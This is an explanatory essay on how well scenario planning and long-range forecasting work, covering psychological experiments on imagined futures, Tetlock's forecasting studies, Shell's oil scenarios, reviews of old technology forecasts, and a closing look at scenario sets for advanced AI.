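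The government recognised some of the gaps before 2020. A simulated outbreak of MERS in 2016 led to recommendations to study South Korea's response and compare quarantine with voluntary isolation, but the health department didn't complete either task. Exercise Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons, and ministers set up a board to act on them. But in January 2019, Hammond's unit paused all but a few essential activities to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and Northern Ireland stopped updating its guidance on how hospitals and care services would handle a surge of influenza patients.

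Britain then left with a deal, so officials had moved staff off pandemic planning shortly before the pandemic to prepare for a no-deal exit that didn't happen. Two former ministers told the inquiry that the no-deal preparations had helped anyway. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could move to the pandemic response, and it had larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. The board had also missed its original deadline of early 2018 before the no-deal work took over. In June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, officials had still not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus.

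## Does imagining scenarios improve people's judgement of the future?

People who imagine an event tend to think it more likely, even when they have learned nothing new about it. This complicates scenario planners' hope that people who have imagined several futures will judge the real one better. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) studied 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning.

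In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season bowl game, but imagining had no such effect on predictions of the team's record. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, which made no difference. Carroll attributed the results to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging an event more likely when it comes to mind easily.

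Imagining can also change what people do. In 1982, the psychologist Larry Gregory and his colleagues asked homeowners to imagine watching and enjoying cable television, and these homeowners were later more likely to subscribe. Wack would have welcomed this effect at Shell, where most managers had seen the scenarios and carried on as before. But these experiments provide no evidence that imagining helps people tell likely futures from unlikely ones.

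### Why detailed stories seem likely

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the combination. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

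Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They found it again when they asked people to estimate the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption. The average estimate was 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Adding an invasion or a price rise gives the outcome a cause, which makes the story easier to believe.

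A more charitable explanation is that the forecasters who read only about a suspension may have failed to think of Poland, while the others realised that an invasion could plausibly lead to a suspension. In that case, mentioning Poland gave the second group a useful idea, and the main error was the first group's lower estimate. The experiment can't rule this out, because no forecaster answered both questions. The two averages are still inconsistent, so at least one of them was wrong. A defender of scenario planning could take the result as evidence that forecasters need scenarios.

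Other experiments are harder to explain this way. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Although the same students answered both questions, 65% of them gave the second a higher figure. The error became much less common when the researchers changed the questions:

| How the researchers asked | Students who made the error |
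|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, also asking what share of the men were over 55 | 31% |
| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, also asking how many were over 55 | 11% |

Planners could use this technique by asking, "Out of 100 futures like this one, in how many does the treaty fail?" and then, "In how many of those does a war follow?" It may work less well for futures, because nobody can count them as they can count men in a survey.

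The fallacy matters most for long stories. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance of all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A reader who checks them one at a time will find every step likely and may feel that the whole story is likely too. The chance is higher if the early steps make the later ones more likely. If the first step has an 80% chance and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 50%.

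By contrast, people underestimate the probability of events that can happen in many ways. If a project has ten independent weak points, each with a 5% chance of ruining it, the chance that at least one will ruin it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. No single story of failure is convincing, so a team that judges the project by imagining how it might go will probably be too optimistic.

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) apply these findings to scenarios about AI and national security. They warn that adding events or vivid detail to such a scenario makes it seem more likely.

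### Support theory

In 1994, Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation called support theory. People judge descriptions of events, they argued, and each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for its alternative B, the judged probability of A is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

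People usually judge an event more likely when it is described in parts, because each part reminds them of evidence they would otherwise have overlooked. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had natural causes at 58% on average. When students instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers added up to 73%.

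The theory also explains how someone can give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Suppose a province could stay in a federation on its present terms, stay with new powers, or leave. An expert who considers any one of these outcomes in detail gives it a support of 2. She should then give the other two a combined support of 4, but she thinks of them only as "anything else" and gives them 3. The outcome she is considering gets a probability of 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%. If she judges all three this way, her probabilities add up to 120%.

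Scenario writers routinely break events into parts, so support theory predicts that their work will inflate probability judgements. The fault-tree experiments fit this prediction, since people assigned too small a share of failures to causes grouped under "all other problems". Partition dependence can also inflate these judgements.

### What happened to Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether scenario exercises improve experts' forecasts as a small part of his study of political judgement, which ran from 1984 to 2003. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, 284 experts took part in the study at various points, including officials, professors and journalists. They made 28,000 predictions, which were often only slightly more accurate than chance.

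Tetlock had experts imagine different ways Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy, as he describes in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which the economist Bryan Caplan summarised on Econlib. Beforehand, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. After the Canadian exercise, the average expert's total was 158%.

A total of 1.58 is wrong whatever happened to Canada, because only one of the outcomes could occur. An expert could correct it by dividing each probability by 1.58, so a 40% chance would become about 25%. But this wouldn't undo the effect of having imagined some outcomes more vividly than others. Tetlock thought that each story absorbed the experts' attention until it became "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

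The exercises also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This evidence is weaker than the 158% total, because accuracy scores depend partly on chance. In 1995, for example, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point. An expert who had raised the chance of secession received a worse score, but a slightly different vote might have given her a better one.

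Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were generally the better forecasters. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, another summary of the book, adds that hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them. But in the scenario exercises, foxes who specialised in the subject inflated their probabilities the most.

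Support theory suggests why. A specialist on Canada can supply convincing details for almost any future, such as how the Maritime provinces would respond if Quebec left or whether Alberta would approach the United States. A fox is also willing to take each of these futures seriously. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss futures that didn't fit their theory, which protected them from the error. However, a hedgehog with the wrong theory will also dismiss the future that actually occurs.

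This result is awkward for planners, who usually want the most knowledgeable and open-minded people they can find. It isn't a reason to invite dogmatic people instead, because a facilitator could catch the mistake that Tetlock's foxes made. The facilitator would add up each person's probabilities and ask them to revise any total above 100%.

### A randomised test

Tetlock later worked with Mellers and colleagues on a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, where they could test training on a much larger scale. In the first year, they randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to nine conditions, which combined three kinds of training with three ways of working. Forecasters received no training, scenario training or probability training. They worked alone, alone but able to see how others' forecasts were distributed, or in teams.

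Both kinds of training took about 45 minutes. The scenario module taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. Collins adds in *Better forecasting* that forecasters learned to examine assumptions, identify drivers and consider best and worst cases, all of which scenario planners also do. But the module also warned against expecting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the mistake Tetlock's foxes had made. The probability module taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

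The researchers then scored the forecasters' predictions on 85 questions about world politics. Scenario training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. The difference between the two kinds of training was less certain, but if they were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 3% of the time. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

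| Forecasters and period | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Shown others' forecasts, first week | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Shown others' forecasts, middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Shown others' forecasts, last week | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
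| Teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Teams, middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Scenario training helped mostly at the beginning. Averaged over the three ways of working, it lowered the score by 0.04 in the first week but by less than 0.01 in the later periods. Probability training lowered it by about 0.06 in the first week and by 0.04 in the last period. Considering more possibilities may help most before much news has arrived, while knowing how often similar events happen may help throughout. These are small differences between rounded averages, and forecasters chose which questions to answer, so the pattern is only suggestive.

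For the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept the methods that had worked best and dropped scenario training. Tetlock said in a class published by Edge (2015) that about an hour of training had improved forecasts by about 10%. He thought that practice mattered more in the long run, and that abstract lessons were useful mainly for helping people learn from experience faster.

One question shows why some planners might not trust an average score. On 1 September 2011, the researchers asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often such events had happened in periods of that length, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the researchers counted this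 as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

Planners care about surprises like this one, but the difference in scores corresponds to a small difference in probability. A constant forecast of 15% would have scored about 1.44, and a constant forecast of 19% about 1.31. The untrained forecasters hadn't foreseen the stabbing either, and one question isn't enough evidence that training makes people worse at anticipating surprises.

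The tournament was a fair test of whether a short lesson in scenario thinking improves short-range forecasts. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year. Imagining alternatives may help people more when they are planning for the next twenty years, because they have less relevant history to work from. But it may also help them less, because they will have forgotten the exercise before anyone can correct their mistakes. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts covering 5, 10 and 25 years to study how far ahead experts can predict, but didn't test scenario training.

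### The evidence in favour

Many scenario planners would say that forecasting scores are the wrong test. They hold that there are so many possible futures that people can imagine them only in terms of plausibility, according to Tetlock and Scoblic's *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021). Accordingly, most studies that favour scenario planning have measured something other than accuracy.

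In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, a scholar of business strategy who studied overconfidence, reported that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. He thought scenarios correct one bias with another, because a coherent story makes an extreme future seem more likely than it is, which offsets people's habit of expecting too little variation.

Widening a range improves a forecast only if the original range was too narrow. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that oil will cost between $60 and $80 a barrel next year, but her 90% ranges contain the right answer only half the time. If scenarios lead her to say $45 to $110, and her wider ranges contain the right answer 90% of the time, her calibration has improved. If her original ranges were already right 90% of the time, she has made her forecast vaguer for no benefit. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025),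 a study of 2,000 national security officials, focuses on overconfidence but notes that underconfidence is also harmful because it can discourage leaders from taking feasible opportunities.

Schoemaker's and Tetlock's results are more compatible than they look, because in both cases scenarios made unusual futures seem more likely. Someone who widens her range for the price of oil automatically becomes less sure of the middle, but if she gives separate probabilities to several outcomes, she can raise one without lowering another. Asking people for ranges, or for probabilities that must add up to 100%, may therefore keep much of the benefit of scenarios while avoiding the worst of the error.

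Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved the quality of decisions. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are reworded, as when patients prefer an operation with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Reducing this bias makes people's judgements more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. A decision made in an experiment also has no later results to judge it by, so someone has to rate its quality.

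Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied how practitioners judged long-range investments in freight transport. After considering a scenario, the practitioners tended to think better of an investment if it would be useful in that scenario and worse of it if it wouldn't. Working through several scenarios made them more inclined to choose flexible investments. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a plan that works in different futures. But it also means that whoever writes the scenarios has a good deal of influence over which investments look attractive, whether or not those scenarios are likely.

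In 2023, Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette compared earlier reviews of scenario planning and found only limited evidence about how effective its different types are. Effectiveness is hard to assess partly because "scenario planning" can mean reading a page of text or attending workshops for a year, and researchers may measure accuracy, confidence, people's choices or their satisfaction with the process.

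Participants' satisfaction is the weakest of these measures. Tversky and Kahneman warned that detailed scenarios often give people an illusion of insight, and a workshop that creates this illusion could receive excellent reviews. Participants may have good reasons to be satisfied, such as hearing a colleague's objection for the first time, but a questionnaire about the workshop can't show whether that led to a better decision.

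Montgomery and Nelson make a better case for imagining futures without estimating how likely they are. They argue that people who use probabilities often round small ones down to zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. Earlier that year, an exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. It showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a sudden rush of patients and that state and federal authorities would disagree over what to do. The participants did not need to know the probability of a smallpox attack to learn from this, because other epidemics would expose the same weaknesses.

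Imagined futures can distort an organisation's priorities. Montgomery and Nelson cite the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, who pointed out that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the country to keep its weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely.

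To avoid this sort of distortion, Montgomery and Nelson recommend that AI scenarios change as little as possible about the world and avoid heroic assumptions about technology, including machine-learning methods that don't yet exist. This would remove many far-fetched stories, but a planner who followed the advice strictly could never consider the invention of a better method. Because AI changes so fast, that is one of the futures she most needs to think about.

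## How accurate were past scenarios and long-range technology forecasts?

Most experiments on scenario thinking last about a year or less, so evidence about longer periods has to come from scenarios and forecasts whose dates have passed. The most cited example is Shell's warning of the 1973 oil shock. In a press release marking forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2012) credited its planners with highlighting "many key world trends and discontinuities".

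### What Shell foresaw

Michael Jefferson became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, just after the 1973 oil shock. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022) quotes prices from the company's planning documents that are much lower than Shell's reputation for foreseeing the shock suggests. In January 1971, the planners didn't expect oil to cost more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or $3.50 by 1985. The highest price in their January 1973 scenarios was $6.15, in one called "Energy Crisis". A year later, the official price of Saudi Arabia's main grade of oil was $11.65.

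The planners also got the date of the crisis wrong. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), which draws on Wack's papers and British government records, reports that in September 1972 Wack told senior managers to expect a "major discontinuity", probably around the time of a meeting that the oil producers' cartel, OPEC, had planned for 1975. In May 1973 the planners wrote a separate report on how a crisis would affect the world economy, though they admitted that it rested on "an extreme assumption". They were visiting governments to persuade them of the danger in October 1973, and the embargo began later that month.

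Shell's planners expected the right kind of event, but two years later than it happened and at about half the actual price. The warning was still useful, because a refinery that could survive oil at $6.15 was in less danger at $11.65 than one whose owners had planned for $2.75.

Historians disagree about whether the scenarios changed what Shell did. Bretton Fosbrook doubts that they had much effect on its operations and sees the method more as a product of business-school teaching. Turnbull agrees that Wack's reputation owes much to later self-promotion and to two admirers who went on to sell management books. But he thinks Wack's papers show that his work influenced the company.

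Some of that influence cost Shell money. The planners had argued that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of reactor. Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. Jefferson thinks the scenarios did more good when they discouraged investment. In 1981, for example, he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk senior managers out of an expansion that they wanted Shell's refining planners to justify.

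Wack's later judgements were less successful. In 1974 he and his colleague Ted Newland took seriously a scenario called "A New Belle Epoque", after Europe's peace and prosperity before the First World War. Most of their team preferred a gloomier one. According to Jefferson, the two men then paid too little attention to the risk of another Middle East crisis and prepared too late for the collapse in oil prices that followed it. Jefferson has a personal stake in this account, since he also recalls privately guessing a price of $10 to $12 before the 1973 shock and foreseeing in 1976 that the Shah of Iran would fall. The prices in the planning documents don't depend on his memory, though.

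Even a perfect forecast of the oil shock would be weak evidence for scenario planning. Jefferson describes at least ten sets of scenarios and related reports that Shell's planners wrote between 1971 and 1978, and most people have heard of only one or two. Turnbull notes that other oil companies also warned governments of shortages. Suppose 50 organisations publish scenarios, and each has only a 5% chance of describing the next great shock by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Business schools would then teach that organisation's success and forget the other 49. A fair test has to start with forecasts chosen without looking at how they turned out.

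### One hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright asked a panel of eight experts to grade the whole list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). Muehlhauser describes the grading and works out what it implies about the forecasters' confidence in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016).

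Each expert scored each forecast from 1 to 5: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good prediction that had come true, 3 for something that might still happen, 4 for a wrong forecast, and 5 for one that left the expert wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

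The panel gave its best scores to cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. It gave its worst scores to human hibernation (listed twice, for short and long periods), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

Albright's pass mark was quite strict. If seven experts thought a forecast was good and had come true, but the eighth thought it hadn't happened yet, its average score was 17 ÷ 8 = 2.125 and it failed. But vague wording made it easier for some forecasts to pass. The experts disagreed widely over items such as new techniques for keeping fit, which could describe almost anything.

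About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were accurate, compared with no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields, which included health, transport and defence. Albright asked whether computing had been easier to predict because of Moore's law, the observation published by the engineer Gordon Moore in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Anyone who trusted the trend could estimate how powerful computers would become, though not what people would do with them. Kahn and Wiener had no similar trend to guide their forecast about hibernation.

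Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They treated a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser reads this as odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances between about 17% and 83%, so everything on the main list should have had a chance above 83%. If they had given each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance and 45 had happened, their average Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.02 + 0.55 × 1.62 = 0.90. Someone who answered 50% every time would have had a better score of 0.5.

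Kahn and Wiener denied that their book tried to predict any particular aspect of the future, and might have rejected this calculation. But calling an innovation "very likely" by a given date seems to be a prediction. The grading also couldn't account for omissions, so a list of 100 innovations could be entirely correct and still leave out the most important one.

### Larger collections

Older predictions did about as well as Kahn and Wiener's. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise made at most a small difference to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made none. Predictions that things would stay the same were right about as often as predictions of change.

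Military forecasters seem to have done better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 1990s forecasts of the technology that armed forces would have by 2020, and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. A summary for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), put it at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate. Military technology may be easier to predict because weapons take a long time to develop. Some of the equipment for 2020 was probably already in development in the 1990s, and the armed forces could fund the technology they expected.

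These studies can't show which methods work best, because different people made different kinds of forecast. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared nine attributes of technology forecasts, including their method. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend in cost or performance, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

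Forecasts that relied on experts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. For example, an engineer may know that a new battery will work, but falling prices may better indicate when people will be able to afford a car that uses it. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so adding a few years to all of them would not have corrected them.

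Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, also wrote a longer study for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and checked 1,055 against later evidence. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess. But the team couldn't use the attributes it had recorded to predict which forecasts would be accurate, so a planner can't tell how far to trust a new forecast from its method and length.

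### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Open Philanthropy, a funder of long-term projects, wanted to know how far ahead it could sensibly predict. Muehlhauser, who was then working there, commissioned a follow-up study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, in which Mullins (2018) set out to check at least 400 long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from this study or any of the others he had found.

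Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess, and it's unclear from the forecast whether such a machine would count. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. Testing a prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 requires deciding where each city ends and finding its population in the right year.

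Precise forecasts can also look better or worse depending on how someone scores them. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong by less than 3%. But the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, so the predicted rise was 53 and the actual rise was about 43, which makes the prediction nearly a quarter too high. Scored by date, the forecast was about five years early, because the concentration reached 380 around 2005.

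Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Nobody can tell whether they were skilful or had chosen easy questions without a simple forecast for comparison, such as a continuation of the trend. Fye and Mullins compared the forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser didn't find those comparisons convincing.

He had other doubts. Few forecasters expected anyone to check their predictions, so they had little reason to try hard. Researchers hadn't assigned methods to forecasters at random, so the people who used quantitative methods may have been working on more predictable technologies. A modern forecaster who knows about these studies and has practised giving probabilities may also do better than earlier forecasters did.

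### Tetlock's twenty-five-year forecasts

Tetlock and colleagues could avoid several of these problems because Tetlock had asked for probabilities on precise questions in 1988 and 1997. The last of the 25-year deadlines passed in 2022. He hadn't expected much from the forecasts. Muehlhauser quotes his earlier opinion that nobody had shown they could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

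Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that various borders would change, through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate. He left out countries such as Iceland that were obviously not going to build a bomb.

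The table gives average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Tetlock's later tournament used a scale from 0 to 2, so its scores need to be halved for comparison. The "base rate" column shows the score for giving every country or border the same probability of change, equal to the share that did change. Forecasters could not have known that share in advance, so this is a demanding comparison.

| Subject and period | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
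|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts on nuclear weapons made better forecasts than non-experts, and their advantage lasted for 25 years. They gave higher chances to countries that became declared nuclear powers within that time (an average of 72%, compared with 52% from non-experts) and lower chances to countries that didn't (9%, compared with 13%). Experts on borders had no such advantage. They gave an average chance of 37% to the borders that changed within 25 years, slightly less than the 41% from non-experts.

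Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions may be enough to predict whether a country will acquire nuclear weapons. These include whether it has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether alliances or sanctions could dissuade it. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that sanctions could not overcome nationalist passions in South Asia and North Korea. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

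Those three countries were the only ones on the list that became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' success depends on very few events. Only 15 of the participants counted as experts on nuclear weapons. They spent about a minute on each country, and the scale had no option between 0 and 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero. The study is good evidence that some long-range forecasting is possible, but it can't show how much of the future is predictable, because Tetlock chose subjects that forecasters had a good chance of predicting.

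Most forecasters who saw a real risk of a border changing within five years also raised their estimates for longer periods by less than a constant risk would imply. If a border has a 20% chance of changing in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance of changing in 25 years is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A planner who asks only about the next few years may therefore underestimate the risk over the life of a power station.

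The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The nuclear experts said 5% on average and the others 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. But if a nuclear war had started by 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85, which is worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the best forecasters will look worst after any disaster that experts had been quicker than others to dismiss. This is a good argument for writing scenarios about such disasters even when the people with the best records think them unlikely.

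### Did the outcome fall inside the range?

It is fairer to judge a scenario set by whether the outcome fell within its range than by whether one scenario came true. The result can depend on what is measured. Shell's January 1973 set included a disruption in the oil supply, but the price that followed was nearly twice the set's maximum. A manager could therefore have relied on the set to learn whether a shortage was possible, but not to estimate how much cash the company would need.

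Some of Shell's other scenarios included what later happened. In 1976 its planners expected nuclear power to supply nearly 50% of electricity by 1990, but they added a "nuclear disappointment" case in which the world would need more oil and coal. In 1990 nuclear power supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity. In 1986 Shell UK expected wind to make a small but growing contribution by 2010, and wind supplied about 3% of Britain's electricity that year. In one of Shell's two global scenarios from 1992, solar and other renewable power became cheaper than fossil fuels in many places by 2020, which did happen.

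Shell's planners didn't say how confident they were in their ranges, so readers still can't tell whether this is a good record. Missing the 1974 price could have been bad luck, but the size of the miss suggests overconfidence. The range was supposed to include a crisis, yet it only went up to a little over twice the old price, and producers charged about four times the old price.

A range of forecasts can be too narrow because the forecasters all share an assumption. In 2002 Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey reviewed forecasts from 1950 to 1980 of US energy use in 2000. Most were too high. As New Space Economy notes, the forecasters hadn't allowed for surprises such as the efficiency improvements that followed the oil embargoes. Many had assumed that energy use would keep growing along with the economy. When forecasts share an assumption like this, the gap between the highest and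 lowest reflects only disagreement about other things, so it is a poor guide to what will happen if the assumption is wrong.

The US National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the American government, asked outside scholars to review its four earlier *Global Trends* reports before it published *Global Trends 2030* in 2012. The reviewers thought the reports had taken America's central place in the world too much for granted. Scenarios that differ over wars, trade and technology can all share an unstated assumption about the country whose government commissioned them.

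Readers often treat the middle scenario as the forecast, even when a set of scenarios covers a wide range. In 2010 the International Energy Agency published three scenarios that differed in how far governments would go to cut emissions. In the middle one, the world's solar capacity reached about 180 gigawatts in 2024. The Energy Watch Group, a network that supports renewable energy, pointed out in 2015 that the world had already built that much. By the end of 2024, the world had about ten times as much.

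The agency usually answers that its scenarios show where certain policies would lead and are not predictions. This is true, but a manufacturer deciding whether to build a solar factory needs a prediction and can easily mistake the middle scenario for one. Readers of climate research made a similar mistake when they treated RCP8.5, the highest-emissions scenario, as a prediction.

Forecasters often predict the right technology but misjudge its timing. In 1977 Shell's planners identified solar panels as the only alternative to oil likely to become much cheaper, and thought their cost might drop by 90% between 1985 and 2000. The cost fell much less than that by 2000, then fell faster than almost anyone expected. The planners also doubted that solar power would have a major impact before the first few decades of the twenty-first century, which was about right. The scholars who reviewed the *Global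 Trends* reports also found that the reports predicted the direction of change better than its speed. They correctly predicted China's rise and Russia's decline, but underestimated how fast China would rise.

A wrong date can ruin a plan that depends on it. An investor who built a solar factory in 1985 because of Shell's cost estimate could have gone bankrupt long before the estimate came true. A government that expected to have until 2024 to prepare its grid for 180 gigawatts of solar power would have been nearly ten years late.

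Forecasters have had even more trouble predicting how people will respond to a technology. Wise found that Americans' predictions about the effects of new technology were significantly less accurate than their predictions about the technology itself. Kahn and Wiener's list included automated grocery and department stores. These were technically feasible by 2000, but most shoppers showed little interest. The American energy forecasters made the opposite mistake. They knew engineers could make cars and buildings more efficient but underestimated how readily people would pay for this once oil became expensive.

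## How have sets of scenarios for advanced AI held up?

AI researchers disagree so much about the future of their field that many of them must be wrong. In a 2024 essay for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke used this disagreement to argue for scenario planning. Katzke cited a large survey by Grace and colleagues in which the researchers' answers also changed with the wording of the questions, so even the average answer was a poor guide. Skilled forecasters had no obvious advantage, because there are no earlier inventions of advanced AI to show how often things go well. On yes-or-no questions about AI, the forecasting site Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1, where always answering 50% scores 0.25.

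Katzke wanted scenarios to complement forecasts. Most plans will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners still have to decide which scenarios are more likely. But they can use the scenarios to identify which questions are worth forecasting.

The first sets of AI scenarios were small. The economist Anton Korinek varied only when AGI would arrive, with one scenario for about five years, one for about twenty years and one for "business as usual". The AI company Anthropic varied only how hard it will be to make AI safe, also with three values. Katzke combined the two factors into nine scenarios to show why combinations matter. A planner might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but if safety turned out to be easy, she might want it sooner. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether the European Union could enforce its competition law on AI developers, had 486 combinations but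 examined most factors separately, so they could easily have missed effects that depend on how factors combine.

Kilian and colleagues used morphological analysis to make a far larger number of possible futures manageable. Their 14 factors had a total of 47 values, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts on each factor, used the answers to work out which values went together, and chose four scenarios that captured the main clusters ("balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence"). But the clusters came from expert forecasts, so, as Katzke pointed out, they can predict events only as well as those forecasts do. The method is therefore not an alternative for people who turned to scenarios because they distrusted the experts.

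### The British set, three years later

GO-Science wrote its first scenarios for 2030 in 2023. For each one, it suggested "turning points" in 2025 that would lead to it, so this set is easier to check than most.

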